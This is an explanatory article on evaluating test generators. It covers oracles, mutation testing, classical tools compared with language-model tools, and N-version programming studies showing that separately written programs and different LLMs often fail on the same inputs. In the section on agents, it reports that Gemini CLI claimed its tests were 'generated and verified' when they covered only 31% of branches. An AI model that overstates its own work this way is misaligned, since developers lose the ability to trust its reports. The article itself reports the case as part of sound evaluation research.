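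Symbolic execution works out test inputs from the conditions in a program. The tool replaces the input with a symbol and follows the program, splitting into two cases at each condition and recording what must hold in each. A solver then finds an input for every path. A correct leap-year program that checks divisibility by 4, 100 and 400 in turn has four paths, and the solver might return 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000. Those four inputs catch both wrong programs. But the number of paths can double with every condition, so 30 independent conditions in a row give more than a billion paths. Concolic tools reduce the work by running a real input, recording the conditions along its path, reversing one of them, and solving for an input that takes the other branch.

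### Where the expected outputs come from

Except in property-based testing, classical test tools produce inputs but can't work out what a correct program should return. *Nexus* (2025) describes most of the research on these tools as generating inputs "accompanied by regression oracles". An oracle is a source of expected outputs. With a regression oracle, that source is the program itself, so the tool runs the program and writes the result into the test.

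If EvoSuite ran on a leap-year program that checks only for divisibility by 4, it could write a test that expects True for 1900, and the faulty program would pass. *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation* (Haratian, Akar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gkikopouli and others which found that EvoSuite tends to confirm a program's current behaviour. Such tests can reveal when a later version behaves differently, but on their own they can't show that the current version is wrong unless it crashes, hangs or breaks a stated property.

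Running the tool on a faulty program also misdirects the search. A program that omits the leap-year rule for multiples of 400 has no branch for it, so covering every branch doesn't require testing the year 2000. The reference solution has that branch and also gives the expected output, but any faults in it would pass into every test, just as they do when it settles disagreements.

The tools' results can still change between checks for reasons unrelated to the generator. Most of them make random choices, new versions may behave differently, and a faster computer can try more inputs within a limit of 120 seconds. Developers can keep the version and random seed the same, and limit the number of inputs instead of the time.

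### New inputs and comparisons between programs

When developers compare two generators on a pool of inputs that the generators produced, the comparison misses any kind of input that neither one produces. Suppose a task takes a list of numbers, and both the current generator and the snapshot always write lists without repeated values. They may agree on every input in the pool and still both be wrong about repeats. A fuzzer that draws short lists of small numbers will produce repeats often. Developers can add its inputs to the pool, have both generators predict the outputs, and check the predictions against the reference solution.

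In differential testing, developers run several programs on the same input and look for different outputs. If the task has a single correct answer, a difference proves that at least one program is wrong, even if nobody knows the answer. Valentin and colleagues' incoherence measure is differential testing on two programs from the same model.

The most useful programs to check this way are those the generator's tests have accepted. Suppose the coder writes 16 programs for a task and the generator's suite accepts ten. Developers run these ten and the reference solution on 5,000 legal inputs from a fuzzer, and three of the ten disagree with the reference solution at least once. If the reference solution is right, the suite accepted at least three wrong programs, and each input that produced a disagreement would have caught at least one of them. Developers can repeat this with the same 16 programs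 at later checkpoints to see whether the generator is becoming more permissive.

Without a reference solution, developers can compare the accepted programs with one another, but this misses errors that all the programs share. If ten leap-year programs all omit the rule for years divisible by 400, they will agree on every year.

### Counting planted faults

Mutation testing measures a test suite without relying on the coder's mistakes. A tool copies a correct program many times and makes one small change in each copy, such as replacing < with <= or deleting a condition. The mutation score is the share of these altered copies, called mutants, that the suite catches. The tool depends on the language. According to *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), PIT alters compiled Java code, while Cosmic Ray alters Python source code.

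A test should count as catching a mutant only if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Otherwise a test with a wrong expected output would seem to catch almost every mutant, since nearly every program fails it. The scoring in *Test vs Mutant* (2026) therefore ignores failures that also occur on the original program. This rule hides unsound tests, so developers need to report their share separately.

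Mutation scores are harder to raise than coverage. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) notes that a test that calls a method without checking anything meaningful still increases coverage.

Suppose the reference solution for a task has 12 mutants, labelled A to L. The old snapshot's suite catches 9, the current generator's catches 8, and a fuzzer catches 7 when the reference solution supplies its expected outputs:

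| Mutants | Snapshot | Current generator | Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | caught | caught | caught |
| F, G | caught | caught | missed |
| H | caught | missed | caught |
| I | caught | missed | missed |
| J | missed | caught | missed |
| K | missed | missed | caught |
| L | missed | missed | missed |

The current generator has lost two mutants, H and I, and gained one, J, so the totals show a loss of only one. The snapshot's tests for H and I show which cases the current generator has stopped testing. The fuzzer also catches H, so its inputs can fill that gap even if the developers no longer have the snapshot. The fuzzer's main contribution is catching K, which both versions of the generator miss, so comparing the two versions could not have revealed it. All three miss L, either because catching it takes a rare input or because no input can.

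One task with 12 mutants is too small to show a trend, so developers would need to add up the lost and gained mutants over hundreds of tasks and compare the totals with the noise floor.

The fuzzer's score is also a useful control when developers switch to new tasks. Suppose the generator's mutation score falls from 70% to 62% on fresh tasks while the fuzzer's falls from 58% to 51%. The fuzzer hasn't changed, so the new mutants are probably harder, and most of the generator's fall may be unrelated to training. If the fuzzer's score falls on the old tasks, something in the testing set-up has changed.

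### Mutants that mislead

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no sound test can catch them. Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by replacing its current best whenever it meets a greater number. A mutant that changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" may replace a 7 with another 7, but it returns the same result for every list. No general method can identify all equivalent mutants, so people often have to inspect the surviving mutants by hand. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) leaves equivalent mutants out of the mutation score. If L is equivalent, the scores in the example become 9, 8 and 7 out of 11.

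*Test vs Mutant* reports that 3.45% of the mutants its language model wrote were equivalent, against 2.1% for MAJOR, a classical mutation tool. These small shares matter more as a suite improves. Suppose 34 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent. If a suite catches 900, about a third of the 100 survivors are equivalent, and if it catches 950, about two-thirds of the 50 survivors are. Contest problems can add another kind of equivalent mutant, which differs from the original only on inputs that the task forbids. Counting such mutants would reward a generator for writing illegal inputs.

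Planted faults may also be unlike the mistakes a coder makes. A typical mutant is a correct program with one small slip, while a coder may misread the task, choose a method that fails on large inputs, or leave out a whole rule. A suite can catch most small slips and still miss many of these other mistakes. Some researchers try to plant more realistic faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of 165 open-source applications, builds each mutant from one requirement in the application's specification, so that it breaks that requirement and little else.

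*Test vs Mutant* tests, on a small scale, whether the source of the mutants matters. In its system, AdverTest, one model writes tests, another writes mutants that survive them, and the first then tries to catch the survivors. Of 50 real bugs, the resulting tests detected 27 when the model wrote the mutants and 23 when the mutation tool MAJOR did, a difference that could be due to chance. For a test generator, the coder's own wrong programs are a natural supplement to mutants, because they contain the mistakes the generator's tests have to catch.

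### Language models against classical tools

Recent comparisons between classical test tools and models mostly use Java, the language EvoSuite supports, and they give the model the source code under test. Their results therefore apply only loosely to a generator that works from a task description.

In *Test Wars*, Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2025) compared EvoSuite, the symbolic-execution tool Kex, and TestSpark, a plugin that asks a language model for tests and has it revise them. They used 136 bugs from 24 open-source projects, choosing bugs fixed in 2023 to reduce the risk that the models had seen the code in training. Each tool ran ten times on every buggy class, for about two minutes each time. TestSpark did far better with GPT-4o than with three other models, mainly because the others could read much less code at once.

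| Average result | EvoSuite | Kex | TestSpark with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that compile | 97.3% | 99.99% | 58.0% |
| Line coverage | 46.4% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Branch coverage | 34.9% | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| Bugs reproduced | 5.9% | 7.4% | 0% |

*Test Wars* reports in its abstract that the language model had significantly better mutation scores, but this depends on the measure. EvoSuite had the highest average, 30.56%. TestSpark, the language-model tool, had the highest median, 6.32%, and did better on more classes in class-by-class statistical tests. With a median that low, TestSpark caught very few mutants on at least half the classes.

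Abdullin and colleagues generated tests on the buggy version of the code, ran them on both the buggy and repaired versions, and counted a bug as reproduced if the results differed. A test that recorded the faulty output as correct therefore still counted, as in differential testing. Kex had the lowest mutation scores, partly because it sometimes wrote wrong expected outputs, yet it reproduced the most bugs, so the mutation score may be a poor measure of how many real bugs a suite would find.

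The tools also succeeded on different kinds of code. Kex did better than EvoSuite on 8 of the bugs, EvoSuite did better on 6, and they tied on 2. Kex was strong on complex arguments and bit-level operations. EvoSuite and TestSpark did well on code that processes text, and TestSpark sometimes did better than EvoSuite on unusual text formats.

Haratian and colleagues also found that EvoSuite outperformed GPT-4o. They took 353 changes that developers had made to eight Java projects and checked whether each tool could write at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. EvoSuite succeeded on 36% of the changes and GPT-4o on 13%. GPT-4o got one prompt and no chance to make repairs, and 63% of the tests it wrote did not compile. Only 2% of EvoSuite's tests failed to run.

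Systems that run the model's tests and let it correct them do much better. *Test vs Mutant* compared several on 200 real bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection for Java. EvoSuite and Randoop had 500 seconds per bug:

| Tool | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Randoop | 30.2% |
| EvoSuite | 44.4% |
| ChatUniTest with GPT-OSS-120B | 21.6% |
| ChatUniTest with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.5% |
| HITS with GPT-OSS-120B | 33.9% |
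| HITS with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.4% |
| AdverTest with GPT-OSS-120B | 57.1% |
| AdverTest with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.6% |

HITS, which splits a method into pieces and requests tests for each, does worse than EvoSuite with one model and much better with another. EvoSuite had the highest coverage on these programs but detected fewer bugs than the best systems. All the tools generated their tests on the repaired program and then ran them on the buggy one, so the tests recorded correct behaviour. An audit that runs a classical tool on the reference solution works the same way. This setup may partly explain why EvoSuite did so much better here than in *Test Wars*, but the bugs and time limits also differed.

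*Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 1,454 Java methods, EvoSuite and HITS with GPT-4o had almost the same branch coverage, 80.8% and 81.2%, but HITS had a mutation score of 63.1% against EvoSuite's 43.6%. The paper's own system, TestAgent, reached 83.7%. TestAgent can calculate the mutation score as it runs and use surviving mutants to improve its tests, so part of its lead comes from optimizing for the metric used to evaluate it.

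Some of this evidence is weaker because the Defects4J programs have been public for years, and the models may have been trained on both the bugs and their fixes. *Test vs Mutant* added 47 bugs from projects that were added to a different benchmark after the model's cutoff date, although some of the bugs may be older. HITS detected 61.7% of them and EvoSuite 40.4%, about the same gap as before.

Classical tools struggle most when inputs must follow rules that the code doesn't spell out. *Constraint-Guided Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries* (2025) reports that Pynguin covered only 33.4% of branches in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, and 38.6% when researchers supplied constraints on the inputs. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (Deljouyi, Panichella and Zaidman, 2026) gives an example from a library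 that processes English text. EvoSuite failed to find the input that one branch requires, a phrasal verb written as "gave_up" together with a label that marks it as a verb. The paper's hybrid tool, LLMSuite, gets new tests from a language model whenever EvoSuite's search makes no progress for 20 generations.

On 100 classes from five such libraries, the median results were:

| | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
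|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (GPT-4o) | 32.6% | 38.3% |
| EvoSuite alone | 53.3% | 58.0% |
| LLMSuite | 68.6% | 63.0% |

Even here EvoSuite did better than the model alone, which suggests that EvoSuite's search reached code the model's tests missed. The model's contribution also depended on how good the model was. When Deljouyi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model, Code Llama 13B, and prompted it for one method at a time, average branch coverage was 8.6% lower than with EvoSuite alone.

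### Newer models and the ranking

With newer models, a simple prompt can outperform older test generators built around language models. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) compares HITS and three similar tools with a plain prompt followed by up to five rounds of repair, using the same 2024 models for all of them. On 393 Java classes with GPT-4o-mini, the plain prompt reached a mutation score of 33.8%, against 28.4% for the best of the older tools. With DeepSeek V3, the scores were 46.1% and 30.9%. HITS with a strong model had already detected more bugs than EvoSuite, so a good model with a simple repair loop may now beat EvoSuite too. However, the study didn't include a classical tool, and about 40% of the tests from the plain prompt still failed or did not compile.

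Models that work as agents, running commands and editing files over many steps, have a different weakness. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) found that they tend to stop early and avoid complicated code. In one case, Gemini CLI reported that it had "generated and verified" its tests when they covered 31% of a class's branches. On 80 complex classes, a single run with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite covered 50.5% of lines on average, and eight consecutive runs covered 77.3%. An ordinary coverage tool can detect these gaps without a second generator.

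Frontier agents also leave many planted faults uncaught when they write tests for whole applications. In *TestSuiteBench* they worked from detailed specifications, and 88% of their tests passed on the reference implementation, but their mutation scores stayed below 60%. Their suites were smaller than the reference suites and often missed relevant combinations of inputs. *TestSuiteBench* doesn't report results for EvoSuite or a fuzzer on the same applications, and a search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that runs a 2026 frontier model and a classical tool on the same programs.

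## Do different models fail on the same inputs?

Comparing two generators misses an error when both give the same wrong expected output. If their errors were independent, this would be rare. Two generators that each get 5% of cases wrong would both be wrong on only 0.25%, and even then their wrong answers might differ. Engineers once relied on this reasoning to make aircraft and reactor software safer. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed, to avoid having to work out the right answers. Developers who check a test generator against a comparator make the same assumption if they look only at the disagreements.

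A joint failure is a case that both versions get wrong. A shared error is a joint failure in which the wrong answers match, so

rate of shared errors = (rate of joint failures) × (share of joint failures with matching answers).

Experiments with programs mostly measure how often programs fail on the same input, while experiments with multiple-choice questions measure how often wrong answers match. None of these experiments used a test generator.

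### Why separate work can fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Write θ(x) for the difficulty of input x, which is the probability that a newly written version fails on it, and p for the average difficulty over all inputs. On a given input, two separately written versions both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs gives

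P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero and the versions fail independently. Otherwise they fail together more often than that.

Suppose each version has a 50% chance of failing on the 10% of inputs that are hard and never fails on the rest. Then p, the overall failure rate, is 5%, and two versions would both fail on 0.25% of inputs if their failures were independent. They actually both fail on 10% × 0.5², or 2.5%, which is ten times as many. If one version fails on an input, that input must be hard, so the other version has a 50% chance of failing too.

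The same 5% average can hide very different situations:

| Where the failures occur | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every input | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 20% chance on 25% of inputs | 5% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 50% chance on 10% of inputs | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 80% chance on 6.25% of inputs | 5% | 4% | 5.6% |

In the third row a majority vote is no better than a single version, and in the fourth it is worse, because most versions make the same mistake and outvote the one that is right. Eckhardt and Lee also give a condition under which using several versions is better than using one.

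In the leap-year task, 1900 and 2000 are hard inputs and 2023 is an easy one. Two generators that have never exchanged data could both give True as the expected output for 1900, just because the rule about centuries is easy to miss.

The formula assumes that both versions come from the same population of authors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that people develop by different methods, so that an input can be hard for method A and easy for method B. The variance then becomes a covariance:

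P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Suppose each method has a 50% chance of failing on 10% of inputs. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, both fail on 2.5% of all inputs, as before. If half of them are the same, both fail on 1.25%. If none are the same, the methods never fail together, which is better than the 0.25% expected under independence, and the covariance is −0.25 percentage points.

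For the same reason, a classical tool or a brute-force solver may be better to compare against than another language model. A brute-force solver works poorly on large inputs, while a language model can get a subtle rule wrong on a very small one.

### How many comparators are five comparators worth?

If errors overlap, adding comparators helps less than their number suggests. A common way to express this is the effective number of comparators:

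effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of comparators and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Five comparators with r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7 independent ones, and twenty count as 1.9. The number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. In the example with 10% hard inputs, r is Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)) = 0.0225/0.0475, or 0.47.

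The formula applies to averages, such as the average error rate of several comparators. It comes from the correction used when a generator writes many tests for one task. It does not determine how many of the current generator's errors a group of comparators would expose, because that depends on how difficulty varies among those errors.

Suppose a comparator repeats half of the current generator's errors on average. If five comparators each have an independent 50% chance of repeating any given error, all five would repeat only about 3% of the errors, and at least one would disagree on the other 97%. But suppose half of the errors are easy to make, and each comparator has a 90% chance of repeating them, while the other half are unusual and the chance is 10%. One comparator still repeats half of the errors on average, but all five now repeat about 30%, almost all of them easy errors. A second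 or third comparator therefore removes many more of the unusual errors than of the easy ones.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, without discussing it. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, using 15 conditions such as whether a set of points fits in a circle of a given size. Each student had 15 sample inputs with their correct outputs, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

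Six of the 27 programs had no failures, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. The test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failures in common. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

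Some of the common faults came from gaps in the students' mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

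The two programs with the 180-degree fault failed different numbers of times, 231 and 37, because the rest of their code differed. The first failed on every input where the second did, and on 194 others. Comparing the two programs on those 194 inputs would have exposed the fault, so two generators with the same misconception can disagree on some inputs.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally tested one small program and concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, without claiming that the method never works.

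### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with language models instead of students. They used 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, in five coding agents. Each model wrote the launch program in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification, giving 69 attempts. The 48 programs that passed 200 random tests then ran on a million inputs.

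Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different agent or programming language gave limited protection against shared failures. Where both programs in a pair had failures, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent.

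Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit in a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) lie almost on a line. The circle through them has a radius of 4.25, but a circle of radius 2 can contain them. If the condition gives a radius of 3, the faulty programs report that the points don't fit.

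The Rust programs failed only on these two conditions, and at least two Rust programs failed together on 419 inputs. The circle mistake therefore accounts for at least 419 of the 429 joint failures. A model's developer also mattered. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the 200 tests then ran without a failure, so comparing against any of them would have exposed the circle mistake.

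Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting with all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, mostly because voting removed mistakes that only one program made. The published figures are exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs because of the circle mistake, and two other programs failed together on ten further inputs. Then 5,406 groups would contain at least two of the 18, and 46 would contain both of the other two. That gives 5,452 groups with failures and an average of 130.99 failures across all groups, both of which match the experiment.

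On this explanation, voting removed about 10,000 failures that only the worst program had. It did little about the circle mistake, which affects 18 of 48 single programs (37.5%) and 31% of the groups. Comparing two programs would have worked somewhat better than voting. If developers compared a program that has the circle mistake with another chosen at random, the second would have the same mistake 17 times out of 47, or 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, the two programs would disagree and someone could investigate.

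### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

Both of those experiments used a single program, so their results may depend on its geometry. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems instead. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages with three kinds of prompt, five times for each combination. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so they didn't include the largest models of 2026. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard, and programs that failed any of three basic tests.

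They measured whether two programs failed the same tests more often than expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures on average. If they share 4, that is 3.1 standard deviations above the expected number. Across all pairs, the average was 2.04 standard deviations above the expected number, and 65.9% of pairs had significantly more shared failures than expected by chance.

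The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's theory shows that differences in difficulty are enough to cause joint failures, so the 65.9% may not reflect any special similarity between the models. The cause doesn't matter to developers who want to find errors by comparing generators, because two generators that fail on the same input may agree on the wrong answer.

On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average rose from 2.04 to 3.39 standard deviations, and the share of dependent pairs rose to 71.78%. Part of this rise probably comes from the number of tests, T. The measure equals the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), so it grows with T even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and on average 20.6 edge cases, so the two averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 and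 0.8, a much smaller difference. If the three basic tests were taken from the ten ordinary ones, the difference is even smaller or disappears. The overlap between models is large in both groups, but the evidence that it is larger on edge cases is weaker than it first appears.

Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how much a majority vote helped. A program counted as reliable if it passed every test for its problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To see how much the overlap cost, they divided this gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

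| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most and changing the prompt helped least, so asking the same model again in different words gives developers little of a second opinion. Even among different models, voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

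Programs that look different can still have the same fault. In C++, programs from different models often failed the same tests, even though their average CodeBLEU similarity was 0.55, against 0.76 for programs from the same model. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) separates three kinds of difference: in how programmers work, in the programs they produce, and in when those programs fail. Only the third kind helps to expose errors, though engineers hope that each kind leads to the next. Two test generators that write tests in very different styles may still expect the same wrong output.

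Programs can also fail in different ways for the same reason. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 partly correct programs and found one problem in which 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, though nearly all were based on the same misunderstanding of the task. The task depended on how values are arranged on a grid, but the programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. Comparing their outputs would often have revealed that something was wrong.

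### When two models are wrong, do they give the same answer?

The experiments so far have counted cases where two programs both fail, but a comparison misses a wrong answer only when both programs give that same answer. Two wrong answers to a True-or-False question always match, but whether two wrong numbers or lists match depends on the kind of mistake. Two generators that misread a rule in the same way will probably give the same wrong number, while two that make slips in a long calculation probably won't.

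In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' errors on multiple-choice questions. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guess at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
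| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The expected figures differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most of the Hugging Face ones have nine.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Two related Llama models, one of which also handles images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Public information doesn't always reveal which models are this similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A developer who used both as independent comparators would in effect have only one.

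The errors of more accurate models matched more often. According to the paper's regression for HELM, the wrong answers of two models from different companies would match about 60% of the time if both had average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation more accurate.

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came to a similar conclusion with a different measure, CAPA. Plain agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right on 81% of questions, and would occasionally choose the same wrong option. CAPA corrects for this agreement and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so it can distinguish a model that is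 95% sure of an answer from one that is 40% sure. Kim and colleagues note that their measure ignores these probabilities and that CAPA may be better where they are available.

A result from questions without fixed options seems to conflict with these two studies. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives every time. They asked models trivia and science questions, collected each model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled ones, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

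The 9.6% and the 60% measure different things. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues start from questions that one model got wrong, including those that the other got right. Llama 3.1-70B is also a much larger model, and it counted as repeating Qwen's error only if it gave the same wrong answer all 16 times. It may have repeated the error more often in single answers. Two wrong answers are also less likely to match on an open question than on a question with three wrong options, because an open question has many more possible wrong answers.

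A developer comparing generators needs to know how many of the current generator's errors the comparator repeats, so the figure that starts from one model's errors is more relevant. The 9.6% is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models and from factual questions. A model may get a fact wrong because of its training data, while working out an expected output requires reasoning about rules, and the launch program shows that many models can make the same mistake in that reasoning.

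Sampling a generator repeatedly can't reveal its self-consistent errors, so Valentin and colleagues' incoherence measure misses them. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Detectors that rely on how much a model's answers vary did about as well as random guessing on self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse.

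Tan and colleagues found that a second model helped to detect self-consistent errors. They trained a small classifier to recognise wrong answers from the internal activity of the model that had produced them, then added a second classifier that used the activity of another model reading the same answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the probability of ranking a correct answer above a self-consistent error rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama 3.1-70B as the second model, and to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B. With small second models, the figures were 0.845 for Llama and 0.836 for Qwen. In this experiment, the size of the second model made more difference than its family.

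### Do better models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models have more distinct patterns of failure. As models improve, comparing them becomes less useful if the first finding holds for test generators, and more useful if the second does.

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues measured how often two programs failed the same tests, without checking whether the outputs matched. Kim and colleagues measured how often the answers matched once both were wrong. Stronger models could easily fail together less often but give the same wrong answer more often when they do. Suppose two weak generators each get 40% of cases wrong, are both wrong on 20%, and give the same answer in 40% of those. They then make the same error on 8% of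 all cases. Two strong generators each get 8% wrong, are both wrong on 5%, and give the same answer in 70% of those, so they make the same error on 3.5% of all cases. The strong pair has fewer shared errors, but these are 44% of each generator's errors, against 20% for the weak pair. Comparing the two generators' outputs would therefore catch a smaller share of the strong pair's mistakes.

Nogueira and colleagues' measure also tends to give low scores to pairs with unequal accuracy. Suppose a strong program fails one of ten tests, and a weak program fails that test and four others. Their score is only 1.0, even though the weak program fails every test that the strong one fails. Two programs that fail the same five tests score 3.0. Unequal accuracy can't be the whole explanation for low scores, because the pair with the lowest score, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also got the highest share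 of the possible gain from voting, 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

The multiple-choice result has its own weakness. The questions that accurate models get wrong are mostly difficult, and difficult questions often have one tempting wrong option, so these models may choose the same wrong answer. If a question's official answer is wrong, accurate models will also agree on the true answer, and the study will count that as a matching error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may attract better models because they are closer to the correct one.

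Nogueira and colleagues used programming problems, which are closer to test generation, while Kim and colleagues' measure is closer to what a comparison needs. Neither study measured errors in expected outputs. Until someone does, developers shouldn't assume that better comparators make more independent errors, especially on the cases that all models find hard.

### What this means for snapshots

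A snapshot shares its base model, pretraining data and usually much of its reinforcement learning with the current generator. No experiment here compared snapshots from one training run, but the closest evidence suggests that their failures would overlap heavily. Voting among programs from a single model achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, and the two related Llama models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The failures of a generator and a much earlier snapshot may overlap less than those of two samples from the same model, since training changes some of the answers.

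Suppose the current generator gets 100 of 1,000 expected outputs wrong. If a snapshot gives the same wrong output on 80 of these, comparing the two exposes 20 errors. If a separately trained model repeats 40 of the errors, comparing with it exposes 60. Adding more snapshots helps very little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, five snapshots count as 1.09 independent comparators and twenty as 1.1.

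The overlap is useful for measuring change, however, because the shared errors cancel out, leaving fewer disagreements to check. A separately trained model would disagree with the generator in many places for reasons unrelated to recent training.

Generators with different base models can still share errors. If they train on the same reference solutions or ground-truth tests, they can learn the same faults from that data. Even correct tests, when shared in training, can make the generators' remaining errors overlap more. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, which become more reliable with testing and repair but may also become less diverse.

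Suppose two generators each have a 50% chance of being wrong on 20% of inputs, and the training data covers half of those inputs. If training corrects every error on the covered inputs, each generator's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the rate of joint failures falls from 5% to 2.5%. But joint failures go from five times to ten times as common as they would be if the generators failed independently, because both generators' remaining errors fall in the same 10% of inputs, which the training data doesn't cover. Developers can reduce this problem by training the comparator on different tasks or with tests from a different source.

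Changing the input slightly is another option that doesn't require a second model. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took the programs from the launch experiment and, when one failed on an input, ran it again on a slightly different one. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. For a test generator, this could mean changing one number in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding 400 to the year in the leap-year task. If the generator's answer changes, one of the two must be wrong. But a generator that has forgotten the rule for centuries will give the same wrong answer for 1900 and 2300, so the method finds careless errors more easily than misunderstandings.

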